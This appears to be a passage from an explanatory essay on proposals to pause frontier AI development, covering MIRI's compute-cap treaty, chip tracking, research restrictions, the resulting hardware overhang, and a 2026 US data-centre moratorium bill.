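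A much more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Governments would locate existing chips and forbid groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Companies could keep using current models, and factories could keep making chips as long as the coalition tracked the chips.

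The plan by Scher and colleagues allows a large stock of chips to remain, and even to grow. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the chip factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the risk to keep the benefits of existing AI, and rely on monitoring and enforcement to deter violations.

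Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, checking compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Without that restriction, the coalition would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improved. Running at 35% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need roughly six years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate the paper uses, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 11 weeks.

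They suggest keeping the ban until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and then proceeding through a single project under global monitoring. These conditions would make a sudden restart less likely, but only if the agreement lasted that long. If it collapsed, whoever held the stored chips could use them.

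The draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book is stricter about hardware. *Article VIII* restricts research on algorithms, faster AI chips and how to manufacture those chips. The supplement's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* adds that governments could easily stop the production of new AI chips, because only a few suppliers would need monitoring. If governments also halted algorithm research, a pause would add nothing to the overhang, although existing chips could still train or run a great deal of AI.

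Barnett warns that countries might stockpile chips if they expect a ban, so a long public debate could enlarge the overhang before the pause begins. He also expects that governments would find it much harder to locate chips already sold than to track new ones. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they never decide to pause.

American legislators have proposed the reverse of a training pause. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. The House version would also halt the expansion of existing sites (Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Sanders's bill would ban exports of AI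 chips to countries without similar protections (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*), which would make it harder to move the construction abroad.

A moratorium of this kind would slow hardware growth while developers kept training on the chips they had. They would use up the room for larger training runs rather than let it build up, though better algorithms could still bring rapid progress. Fortune (2026) considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.
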